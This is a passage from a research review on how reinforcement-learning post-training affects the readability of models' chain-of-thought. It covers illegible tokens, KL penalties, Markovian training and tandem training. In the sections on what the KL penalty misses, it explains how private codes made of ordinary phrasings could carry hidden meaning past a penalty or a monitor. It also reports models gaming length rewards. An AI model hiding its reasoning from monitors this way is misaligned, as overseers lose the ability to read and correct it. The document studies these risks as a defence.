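### New steps in a language with known rules

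Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied new behaviour in a setting where a program could check every step. They built an artificial language of 20 symbols with rules for rewriting strings, such as one that allows "ae" to become "c". They pretrained a small transformer to apply these rules one at a time, then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol in the correct format, whether or not its steps obeyed the rules.

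The crucial feature was a limit of 256 tokens, which was too short for the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps. For instance, it would turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". These combined steps became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by around round 12,500.

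This is good evidence that outcome rewards can build something new when the old way of working doesn't work, which supports half of the novel-task hypothesis. The other half, that odd language is a side effect, is less well supported. The reward allowed the model to fill its solutions with illegal steps, but the model mostly learned legal ones, which anyone who knows the rules can check.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how their training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses. It samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. A pattern that appears more often in failures than in successes becomes less likely, even if it sometimes appears in a success. When they trained a model only on the successful responses, it kept producing many illegal steps, because every step in a success counted as an example to copy.

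The same logic applies to verbal habits. Under GRPO, an odd word that hurts performance should disappear, while one that has no effect on it can persist through neutral drift, as the account of vestigial text requires.

The result also held in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the simplification of logic circuits. Abdulsalam and colleagues first taught the model single steps with supervised examples, then trained it on the final answer alone. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels that the ordinary method could not finish in the space allowed. Each solution used at least one combined step. The model also applied one kind of shortcut that training had never required. A monitor would see shorter thoughts that leave more out, similar to the clipping in Fast Quiet-STaR.

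### Trying to produce illegible reasoning on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tried more directly to make models reason illegibly. It trained two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by GRPO on GSM8K and a larger collection of maths problems called Big-Math. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the readability of the thoughts from 0 to 100. The experiments varied three sources of pressure: the randomness of sampling, the length of the response, and a reward for moving away from the starting model.

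Randomness in sampling worked best. A setting called temperature controls how often a model samples unlikely tokens. At temperature 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and higher values flatten them. Suppose a model gives the sensible next word a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 100,000 other tokens. At temperature 1 it picks one of the others 0.1% of the time. This rises to about 7% at 1.3 and about 32% at 1.5.

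On GSM8K, training at temperature 1.5 with an extra reward for unpredictable text produced more and more nonsense, while accuracy held steady or rose. Training at temperature 1.3, or without the extra reward, produced little or no nonsense. In a problem about saving for a phone, the smaller model wrote fragments of program code, Thai, Korean and Arabic between its sentences, but it still wrote the calculations in plain English: $800 − $240 = $560, then $560 / $80 = 7 weeks.

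On Big-Math, the nonsense appeared at temperature 1.5 even without the additional reward, which the researchers could not explain. It also appeared when they sampled from the trained model at temperature 1. One thought about planting walnut trees contains "FFFFFF need to find" where an ordinary thought would have a phrase like "Next, I". The model had therefore learned to produce nonsense, and noisy sampling was no longer the only cause. It may have learned this because all the tokens in a response share the same reward.

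The same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. Sullivan and Koller's runs seemed to develop separate habits, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The models that used these odd tokens shared a starting point that may have favoured them, and Sullivan and Koller measured how well models understood one another, not which words they used.

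These runs also show that drift can happen on a familiar task. Models distilled from R1 can already solve school maths problems, so under the novel-task hypothesis they should have drifted little. They mostly didn't drift at ordinary temperatures, but they did at high temperatures, which produced unusual text even though the task required no new methods. This suggests that drift depends on whether a model produces unusual text during training, and that hard tasks are only one way to cause this.

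Length limits had a different effect. The researchers rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for each token above or below a target. With a target of 10 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model settled at about 270 tokens and 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% with a target of 500. With a target of 50 and about 30,000 training problems, it learned to hit 50 tokens almost exactly and largely stopped calculating. Asked how far one runner beat another, it wrote that "the speed of A and B are known", gave a wrong answer, 14 metres, and repeated it. In a third run, the target shrank gradually, and the model ended at around 180 tokens, with accuracy down from a peak of 80% to 47%.

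None of these runs produced a useful shorthand. The thoughts lost their content before they became cryptic, as they did with the log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied. Abdulsalam and colleagues did get compressed reasoning with a length limit. This may be because their tasks had a small set of steps that the model could combine, and their reward didn't penalise small deviations from an exact length.

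Forcing thoughts to be longer may be riskier. A commenter on the project's write-up described training Qwen3-4B to forecast events, a task too hard for its reasoning to help much. Its thoughts kept getting shorter, so the commenter penalized them for straying from a target length. A loose target around 600 tokens gave normal thoughts, one near 1,000 gave strange ones, and one near 1,600, the original average, gave complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. It makes sense, though, that a model with nothing useful to add would fill the space with text that doesn't hurt its predictions.

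The researchers reversed the sign of the KL penalty to reward movement away from the starting model. The models typically solved the problem in clear English and then added a long tail of junk, in one case the same two punctuation marks repeated hundreds of times. This easily earned the reward without disturbing the calculation. At a temperature of 0.3, the thoughts often stayed normal even late in training, presumably because the model rarely sampled anything odd enough to reinforce.

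The researchers believe the models learned to ignore the nonsense rather than reason with it, because the plain-English steps were enough to reach the answer and the models couldn't explain the odd tokens when asked. The first reason is stronger, since o3 also failed to explain its vocabulary and some of its words clearly had a meaning. But the researchers only read transcripts and did not remove the odd tokens to see whether accuracy fell. They note that deleting the tokens from a finished thought could confuse a model that had grown used to them, as in Jose's cutting test. They suggest training two copies of the starting model on the transcripts, one with the nonsense and one without, and comparing their accuracy.

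## KL penalties that hold thoughts near a reference model

A predictive reward gives English thoughts and a private code the same score if they predict equally well. A KL penalty can favor English because it penalizes text that a frozen reference model would be unlikely to write. Researchers developed KL penalties for training that scores the whole response, and most of the evidence about them still comes from that setting. Few experiments show how they affect thoughts.

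### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a given context, let p(T) be the reference model's probability of writing the thought T, q(T) the trained model's probability, and r(T) the reward. Training with a KL penalty maximises

J = Σ q(T) · r(T) − β · Σ q(T) · log( q(T) / p(T) ),

with both sums running over all thoughts. The second sum is D(q ‖ p), measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. The number β is the price of one nat in units of reward. With β = 0.1, a thought that the trained model writes 100 times as often as the reference model costs 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. A thought that both models write equally often costs nothing.

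Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used this objective on a network that composed melodies. They pretrained the network on existing tunes and froze a copy. They then rewarded the original for following rules of music theory and penalized it for diverging from the copy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using a reward from a second model that predicted which text people would prefer.

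The best possible trained model has a simple form:

q*(T) = p(T) · exp( r(T) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(T) = β log q*(T) + β log Z − β log p(T), and substitute it into J. The terms in log p cancel, leaving

J = β log Z − β · D(q ‖ q*).

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so J is highest when q equals q*. *Reinforcement learning* textbooks treat this as a standard result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for sequences of actions.

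Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best model writes only the text with the highest reward, an outcome they call distribution collapse. The penalty prevents this by keeping some probability on every text.

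The Bayesian reading fits a predictive reward especially well. In a version of the earlier example where a shop sold 3 boxes of 12 pencils, the text always continues with "36" and the reader does not change. The reference model thinks "three twelves are 36" 70% of the time, after which "36" has a probability of 0.8, and "about forty" 30% of the time, after which "36" has a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies each thought's probability by the probability of "36" after it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises "three twelves are 36" from 70% to 95%, which by Bayes' rule is the chance that the reference model had that thought, given that "36" came next. With β = 0.1, the update is as strong as if the same evidence had arrived ten times.

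### An English thought against a code string

The constant Z cancels in the ratio of two thoughts' probabilities, so their odds under the optimum are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose an English thought has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1.0, while a code string has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1.2. The English thought is ten million times more likely under the reference model, but the difference in reward multiplies the code string's relative odds by exp(0.2/β).

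| β | Factor by which the reward favours the code | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | English 1.4 million times likelier |
| 0.03 | 790 | English 13,000 times likelier |
| 0.0124 | 10 million | about equal |
| 0.01 | 490 million | code 48 times likelier |
| 0.001 | about 10⁸⁷ | code about 10⁸⁰ times likelier |

The code is 16.1 nats less probable than the English under the reference model, so choosing it adds 16.1β to the penalty. The code also gains 0.2 more reward, so it scores higher overall when β is below 0.2/16.1, or about 0.0124. The English therefore scores higher at β = 0.03 but not at β = 0.01.

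If the two thoughts earned the same reward, the optimum would keep the reference model's ratio of ten million to one at any β above zero. A KL penalty of any size therefore breaks the tie left by the relabelling argument and counteracts neutral drift. If β is very small, though, the effect is weak and random changes may swamp it. When the code predicts better than English, the outcome depends on the size of β.

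Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1 under the reference model. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trains a reader that sees only the thought. It sets β to 0.1 and standardises the rewards within each batch to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose half the thoughts in a batch are the English one and half are the code. Standardising turns their rewards of 1.0 and 1.2 into −1 and +1, so the code's advantage grows from 0.2 to 2. Its extra penalty is still 1.6, so the same β no longer holds the code back.

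The penalty also limits the total divergence at the optimum. Copying the reference model would incur no penalty, so the optimal model's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β. With β = 0.1, that is 10 nats for a whole thought, or 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens. With β = 0.001, it is 1,000 nats, or 1 per token, which allows a lot of strange writing.

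Reward usually grows more slowly than divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that, when models train on human preferences, reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence only doubles the gain in reward. They say their Bayesian account does not yet explain this, but the formula for the optimum gives the same curve if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. A fairly tight penalty would then lose less reward than one might expect, except on tasks where good thoughts are extremely rare.

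Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward for a small model at each distance from the reference model, and their trained models were clearly below it after two million sampled texts. Longer training closed most of the gap. A model would take far longer to sample a code with a probability of one in a billion, so with too small a β, thoughts could stay in clean English during a short run but drift away from it in a longer one.

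### What happened to the text without a penalty

The clearest ablation is an old one on visible text. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue excerpts from novels by 24 tokens, using as the reward a classifier's estimate of how positive the text was. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model gave the same continuation to every excerpt in the published samples: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive on average.

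They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. The text became slightly more varied but stayed just as meaningless, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Variety alone doesn't keep a model in English, because most varied strings aren't English.

With the penalty, the continuations were ordinary prose. After a scene where three people walk up to a police station counter, one continuation began "He smiled at them and waved them in". Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. People preferred these continuations to the original model's in 88% and 86% of comparisons, respectively.

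Those distances were targets. Models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so Ziegler and colleagues raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. A developer who wants thoughts to stay a known distance from ordinary English would probably need to do the same.

Korbak and colleagues list similar losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story writing, video captioning, dialogue and code. In all of these tasks the reward scored the text itself, so a flaw in the scoring could give gibberish a high score. Gibberish can't score highly as directly in a thought, which is rewarded only through its effect on the reader's prediction. A KL penalty could therefore have a much weaker effect on thoughts.

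There is little direct evidence on how the penalty affects intermediate text. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, it made messages somewhat easier for people to understand. It slightly lowered RLP's score, but the RLP paper does not report its effect on the wording. Viteri and colleagues credit the penalty, together with the tendencies of gradient descent, for their method's readable thoughts. Their ablations vary the training algorithm and what the reader can see, but none removes the penalty, so the thoughts might have stayed readable without it.

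### What the penalty misses

The KL penalty depends on how probable a text is, so it can miss a change in what the text means. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that still held the model to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit texts very low scores, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt it was given was innocent.

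A private code made of ordinary English can get past the penalty in a similar way. Suppose the trained model signals one of eight things by choosing among eight equally common phrasings of a sentence. This adds at most log 8, or 2.1 nats, to the penalty, while a single word that the reference model gives a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 if the trained model always writes it. The penalty is a better check on meaning than a general language model in one way, because the reference model sees the context and would give "democracy is a political system" a very low probability in a thought about elephants.

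### Which tokens pay

The charge for a thought adds up token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the charge for the token at position t as

β · ( log q(token | text so far) − log p(token | text so far) ).

The reward usually comes at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is summed over its tokens. A thought of 1,000 tokens that differs from the reference model by only 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. One bizarre word adds a similar amount, 13.8 nats, so we can't tell from the total whether the style changed slightly and harmlessly throughout or the thought contained a short burst of nonsense.

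*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the text a model writes from its decisions about that text, such as whether to stop or try again. In its analysis, the KL penalty on a piece of text grows with the text's length, while the penalty on a decision does not. The paper describes the resulting gradient as a drag back towards the reference model.

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, divides the KL penalty by the number of tokens. This keeps long thoughts from being penalized heavily for their length, but it also weakens the penalty on each strange word. A word that adds 13.8 nats to the undivided penalty adds only 0.0138 in a thought of 1,000 tokens. Unless the reward term shrinks in the same proportion, a model could offset a strange passage by adding plain text around it.

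### Which way the divergence runs

The penalty uses D(q ‖ p), where q is the trained model and p is the reference model. It penalizes the trained model for writing thoughts that are unlikely under the reference, but very little for no longer writing thoughts that the reference would write. If the trained model always writes the same English thought, and the reference gives that thought a probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 4.6 nats, although the drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's measure.

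The penalty's order of the KL divergence is more useful to someone who has to read the thoughts, because only the text the model actually writes needs to be readable. Theorem 3 is about a cap on the opposite divergence, so it does not apply directly to this penalty. However, Korbak and colleagues note that a model almost always has to give up some reward to stay near the reference.

Generative Distributional Control measures the divergence from the target distribution q* to the model, rather than from the model to q*. It gives results comparable to those of a KL penalty. It averages over texts from the target instead of the model's own samples, so it is no longer reinforcement learning in the usual sense. A model trained this way would be under more pressure to keep the full range of its reference model's writing.

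### Penalising the thought or the whole response

A KL penalty on a whole response includes the answer, as Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift does, so it penalizes a model for becoming more accurate. Suppose that, after some thought, the reference model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the trained model gives it 99% of the time. The divergence is 2.2 nats, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for this improvement is 0.22. Viteri and colleagues apply their penalty only to the thought, so the reader can improve without being penalized.

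That freedom has a drawback, because the answer part is where a change in how the reader interprets the thought can show up. In the picture game, "Mike has a hat" fitted both pictures. If a frozen listener chose between them at random and a trained one always chose correctly, the trained listener's KL divergence from the frozen one would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. A penalty on the listener's choice would discourage that private meaning. But the penalty would be just as large if the listener had simply learned to see better, so it cannot separate private meanings from ordinary progress.

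### The cost to new reasoning

The formula treats a code string and an original proof in plain English the same if they have the same reference probability and the same reward. The proof is likely to incur a smaller penalty per token, because each sentence makes the next one fairly predictable. But the penalty still discourages the proof in proportion to how improbable it is under the reference model.

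*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weakening the penalty where exploration is most useful. It multiplies the penalty at each token by a measure of the reference model's certainty at that token, raised to a power. The penalty for departing from the reference model is therefore nearly full where that model was sure of the next token and small where it was undecided. On addition problems, this did better than the standard penalty in models trained on numbers of up to 7, 9, 11 or 13 digits.

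A weighted penalty may suit thoughts well. A model usually has several plausible next steps where its reasoning branches, while grammar narrows its choices inside a sentence. The weighting would let the model try an unusual step but still discourage it from writing "the benz Sibelius" instead of "the benzyne". The experiment doesn't test this because it used addition, which has almost no grammar.

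### Whether current recipes keep the penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning models dropped the penalty in 2025. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these include DAPO (a widely used variant of GRPO), Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo. All of them performed well without it. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements, so it does not prevent good performance.

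The survey describes two ablations of the KL penalty. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty seemed unnecessary for large-scale training and markedly limited the growth in response length. In Skywork-OR1, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the penalty quickly pushed the divergence from the reference model towards zero, and the model's AIME 2024 score levelled off with little improvement. Skywork-OR1 was therefore trained without the penalty.

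*Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a model for medical reasoning, sets β to 0 for nearly the opposite reason. Its model diverged substantially from the reference with or without the penalty. The two reports are compatible because the effect of β depends on reward scale, response length and how the algorithm combines them, so the same β can be far too strong in one recipe and have almost no effect in another.

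The 2026 recipes are divided:

- *iGRPO* (2026) tried several small values of β, starting at 0.0001, and chose 0 to reduce overhead. A penalty requires a frozen copy of the model to score every sampled response, which takes memory and time.
- *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) keeps the penalty. Its frozen reference is a model that has already had supervised training on the reasoning style the developers want.
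- *CatalyticMLLM* keeps it explicitly to prevent the language from degrading and the format from drifting.
- *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* adds it late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in the target language. At that stage it also replaces the reference with a more recent version of the model. Removing both measures caused a substantial drop in performance, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

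Replacing the reference model helps when the original writes too little of the target language to be a useful reference, but it also weakens the protection against drift. If each new reference is 10 nats from the last, the model can move far from the original over ten replacements, even though its KL from the current reference never exceeds 10 nats.

These reasons for dropping or keeping the penalty mostly concern scores, exploration, stability and compute. None of these ablations reports how readable the thoughts were with and without it. A recipe that gains two points on a maths benchmark by setting β to 0 might also make the thoughts less legible, and its published results would not show this. Sullivan and Koller used DAPO in their school maths experiments, so the legibility gaps they found probably come from training without a penalty. They did not run a penalised version, which would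 have directly tested whether the penalty closes the gap and how much it reduces accuracy.

### Rewarding probable text

The KL penalty is close to a simpler method, the language-model prior loss, which adds a multiple of the reference model's log-probability, β log p(T), to the reward. Lee and colleagues used a term of this kind in their translation game. Jaques and colleagues compare the two and point out that the KL penalty also contains the term −β log q(T), which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied.

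Without that term, the best model always writes the single thought with the highest r(T) + β log p(T). In the worked example, the switch from English to code still happens at β = 0.0124, but the top-scoring thought gets all the probability, no matter how small the difference in scores is.

The simpler method also penalizes ordinary writing. At a perplexity of 4.5, which is typical of a good model on Wikipedia, each token of ordinary text has a log-probability of about −1.5. A normal thought of 100 tokens therefore gets a penalty of about 150 nats, or 1.5 units of reward with β = 0.01, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. A KL penalty would be zero for that thought if the trained model wrote such text as often as the reference model did.

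A language-model prior therefore pushes towards short thoughts made of common words. This fits the translation game, where the prior repaired grammar better than content. Ziegler and colleagues' entropy bonus failed for the opposite reason, because it rewarded variety but nothing kept the text in English.

### Early stopping, small steps and ordinary text

A developer can also stop training once the divergence from the reference model reaches a limit. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty instead often makes little practical difference. It reports a finding that, at the same divergence, a penalty lets a model gain more proxy reward (the score used in training) but no more true reward (the quality that score stands for).

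For thoughts, the two methods differ most in long runs. A penalty keeps pulling the wording back toward the reference model, so training can continue at a stable distance from it. Under a stopping rule, training has to end once the model reaches its distance limit. Neutral drift also moves the model toward that limit, without improving its predictions.

Some algorithms also limit how far the model can move in one update. The usual method, clipping, removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion at a time. The limit is relative to the previous version of the model, so many small updates can still take it far from ordinary language. *Gazal-R1* raised the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could grow faster. At that rate, a token could go from a probability of one in a million to one half in about 53 updates, compared with about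 72 at the more common 20%. The higher limit would also let an odd word spread faster if it happened to earn high rewards.

A low learning rate works in a similar way. Ziegler and colleagues' settings allowed each weight to move by at most about 0.1, by the same rough calculation that gave a maximum of 0.0001 for Quiet-STaR. Viteri and colleagues freeze the original weights, train only small added matrices (low-rank adapters), and scale down unusually large gradients. They do this to avoid damage to the model's command of language that later training could not repair. All of these measures slow drift, but none pulls the wording back toward a fixed reference.

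In Quiet-STaR, mixing in ordinary prediction loss ties the model's predictions to human-written text, but the words inside a thought have no human example to match. A KL penalty on the thought constrains those words directly, using the reference model in place of human examples.

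## Training thoughts that another model must be able to read

One way to train a model to write thoughts that others can use is to give each thought to another model and reward the model that wrote it only when the other model does well with it. This tests usefulness to a reader more directly than a KL penalty, which measures how probable a thought is, or R1's language reward, which counts how many of the thought's words are in the right language.

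The earlier table of writers and readers shows why this could work. A code predicted as well as English only when the reader had learned the code too. If the reader is a frozen model that expects English, a writer that switches to the code gets a log-probability of −2.30 instead of −0.11. Longer training can't close that gap, because the reader never learns the code. So it matters whether the reader stays fixed, and in Markovian training the reader changes.

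### Predicting the answer from the thought alone

Markovian training, the method of Viteri and colleagues, hides the question before the model answers. The model reads the question and writes a thought of limited length. The same model then predicts the answer from the thought alone. The reward is

R = log r(x | T) − log r₀(x | T₀),

where x is the correct answer, T is the thought and r is the reader's probability. T₀ and r₀ are the thought and the reader's probability from a frozen copy of the untrained model. This is a predictive reward, but without the context c that Quiet-STaR's reader always sees. An empty thought costs Quiet-STaR little, whereas here it would leave the reader guessing.

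The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. The last column is for a version trained the same way, except that its reader could also see the question.

| Test | Untrained | Reader sees only the thought | Reader also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
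| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question from the reader reduced accuracy only slightly, except on MMLU, where a 150-token thought has to contain everything the reader needs from the question and its answer options.

The gains over the untrained model probably overstate how much better the trained model reasons, because some of the improvement must come from learning to finish within the token limit. Thoughts on GSM8K were limited to 100 tokens, and the untrained model was wordier. On a problem that asks how much more the largest frog weighs than the smallest, it had only reached the equation 10x = 120 when its printed thought ended. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted the result from 120 and stated the answer, 108, in four sentences.

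Viteri and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia, which is closer to Quiet-STaR's setting. The model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote a thought of up to 50 tokens, and predicted the next 100 tokens from the thought alone. On an article about apoptosis, a form of cell death, the trained model mostly repeated the passage in shorter form, under the label "Compressed text". The next part of the article listed the physical changes in a dying cell, which were not in the thought. When the reader can't see the context, much of the thought restates it, so training rewards a good summary at least as much as reasoning.

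### Damaged thoughts and unfamiliar readers

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the trained model used its thoughts by damaging them. They deleted tokens at random, replaced letters or digits, or cut off the beginning or the end, applying each change to between 20% and 100% of the thought. They then compared the loss with that of the version whose reader also saw the question.

On Wikipedia, damaging 20% of the thought lowered the log-probability of the true continuation by 0.24 nats more in the Markovian model than in the other version, and damaging all of it lowered it by 0.98 nats more. The Markovian model also lost more accuracy on the question sets, by 25 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU. The exception was addition, where both versions lost about half their correct answers when only 20% of the characters changed, because every digit in a running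 total matters.

This result partly follows from the method, since a reader that sees only the thought must do worse when the thought is damaged. It confirms that the answer depends on the thought, but it doesn't show whether the thought is readable, because damaging a private code would hurt performance just as much.

The test with other models is more informative about language. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K thoughts to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 throughout training. As the thoughts became more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to the other three models. None of these models had trained with Llama, so none could have learned a code from it. Viteri and colleagues emphasize the GPT-2 result because they consider GPT-2 too weak to decode hidden messages.

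GPT-2's success may not mean much, though. The frog thought ends with "Therefore, the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest frog", so a reader only has to copy the number. The test shows that the thoughts state their answers plainly, but not that GPT-2 could follow the division and subtraction that lead to the answer.

### What keeps Markovian thoughts in English

Hiding the question from the reader can't explain why the thoughts stay readable. The reader shares its weights with the writer and also trains on predicting answers from the thoughts, so the two can adapt to each other. Lee and colleagues' translation game also hid the French from the second agent, and its English still collapsed. Hiding the question may even favour a denser code, since the thought has to carry more information in the same number of tokens.

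Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that, with the question hidden, the thoughts could in principle be written in a code. The KL penalty probably helps to prevent this, but every run included it, so how much it helps is unknown. It also helped that the starting model already wrote English, that the prompts asked it to work "step-by-step", and that each run lasted only about ten hours.

One of their ablations does bear on co-adaptation. They removed the part of the gradient that trains the reader directly, so the reader changed only as a side effect of training the writer. Average accuracy over the five tests fell from 66.6% to 62.0%, mostly because of addition and MMLU, while GSM8K rose from 57.1% to 62.2%. The method therefore doesn't seem to need a reader that learns quickly. A natural next step would be to freeze the reader completely. The untrained copy already used to compute r₀ could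 score the trained model's thoughts too.

### Writing the thought together with a weaker model

Researchers had already tried training a strong model to suit a weaker one in prover-verifier games. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, in which a weak verifier has to learn to reject bad answers from a stronger prover that may be trying to mislead it. Because the verifier keeps learning, the two models could in principle settle on private signals. A dishonest prover makes this harder, since it could use the same signals to get wrong answers accepted. The game rewards solutions that the verifier can check, rather than thoughts that another model can continue.

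Tandem training takes the second approach. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from earlier work on chess. A strong model (the senior) and a frozen weaker model (the junior) write each solution together. Both see everything written so far, and a coin toss decides which of them writes each new word. The senior is rewarded only if the joint solution reaches the right answer. If the senior writes something the junior misunderstands, the junior will probably make a mistake on its next turn, and the joint solution will fail.

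The coin toss makes long coded phrases impractical. Suppose the senior starts a phrase of five code words. It can write the other four only if it wins four tosses in a row, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Otherwise the junior, which hasn't learned the code, interrupts the phrase. A single odd word is much more likely to survive, particularly if the junior can ignore it.

West and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with versions of Llama-2-7b. The senior had learned from the dataset's solutions to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets, and the junior had not. The senior's use of the brackets fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, and it remained more accurate than the junior. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to that language.

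These changes are quick and complete, but the brackets were never hard to read, and some of the original method's effect may come from imitation. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the original method also includes a term that pulls the senior towards the junior on the words the junior wrote. They set this term to zero.

### Tandem training at the scale of reasoning models

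Jiao and colleagues wanted to know whether tandem training still works with long thoughts and a modern algorithm. They cite a report by the ARC Prize Foundation that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, plans its moves in puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand of its own. They also cite evidence that much of the gain from outcome rewards comes from the few tokens where the trained model differs most from the original model. If so, forcing a model back to its old wording could reduce its accuracy.

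They began with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They froze one as the junior and trained the other, the senior, with GRPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A coin toss at each word decided which model wrote next, and only the senior's tokens counted in its updates. If the models had switched only at the ends of sentences, the senior could have kept writing by never ending one. Long formulas caused a similar problem because they contain no word boundaries, so the program also tossed the coin after 32 tokens without a boundary.

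The table compares the tandem model with a model trained with only GRPO and a model trained with GRPO plus a KL penalty towards the same frozen copy. "Alone" is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. "With the junior" is the same figure when the two models take turns writing whole reasoning steps. The last column is the junior's average surprisal per token on the senior's thoughts, in nats.

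| Training | Alone | With the junior | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.56% | 52.40% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 0.118 |

Working alone, the tandem and GRPO models were about equally accurate. They differed by 0.71 points, well within the uncertainty of about two points on each figure. When the junior handled half the steps, the tandem model lost almost no accuracy, while the GRPO model lost about three points. The uncertainty on these joint scores is just as large, but the tandem model did better in tests that compared the methods problem by problem, which covered three of the four benchmarks (p = 0.010).

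The tandem model's word choice also stayed closer to the junior's. Jiao and colleagues counted how often each token appeared in the models' solutions and compared the counts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The tandem model's divergence from the junior was 37% lower than the GRPO model's. Of the tokens whose frequency GRPO had changed most, 91% moved back towards the junior's frequency under tandem training.

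The changed tokens show that the drift was mild. GRPO had taught the model to write more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. The tandem model used more phrases that connect one step to the next than the GRPO model did. GRPO had made some of these, such as "This gives", rarer than in the junior's writing, while the tandem model kept them near the junior's rate. Neither model wrote anything like o3's "disclaim disclaim". A surprise of 0.129 nats means that the junior gave the GRPO model's tokens a typical probability of about 88%, compared with 89% for the tandem model's. The experiment shows that tandem training can reverse a small drift in style, but not whether it can suppress a private code, because neither model developed one.

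Some of the 37% improvement probably comes from the tandem model's shorter training. Jiao and colleagues compared the best version from each run, which was step 120 for the tandem model and step 200 for GRPO. At step 120, the GRPO model surprised the junior slightly less than the tandem model did, though it was also less accurate.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty does not match tandem training. The weaker penalty changed almost nothing, and the stronger one lowered accuracy by more than five points. But they tried only two values of β, one a hundred times the other, so a value in between might have done better. The two methods do differ in that the KL penalty discourages every departure from the junior's wording, whereas tandem training discourages only departures that lead the pair to a wrong answer and so allows unusual steps that the junior can build on.

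Tandem training might also catch some changes of meaning that a KL penalty misses. Baherwani and colleagues' model used "wait" with a private meaning. If an untrained junior had taken over after that word, it would have followed the argument to the wrong answer, and the senior would have lost the reward.

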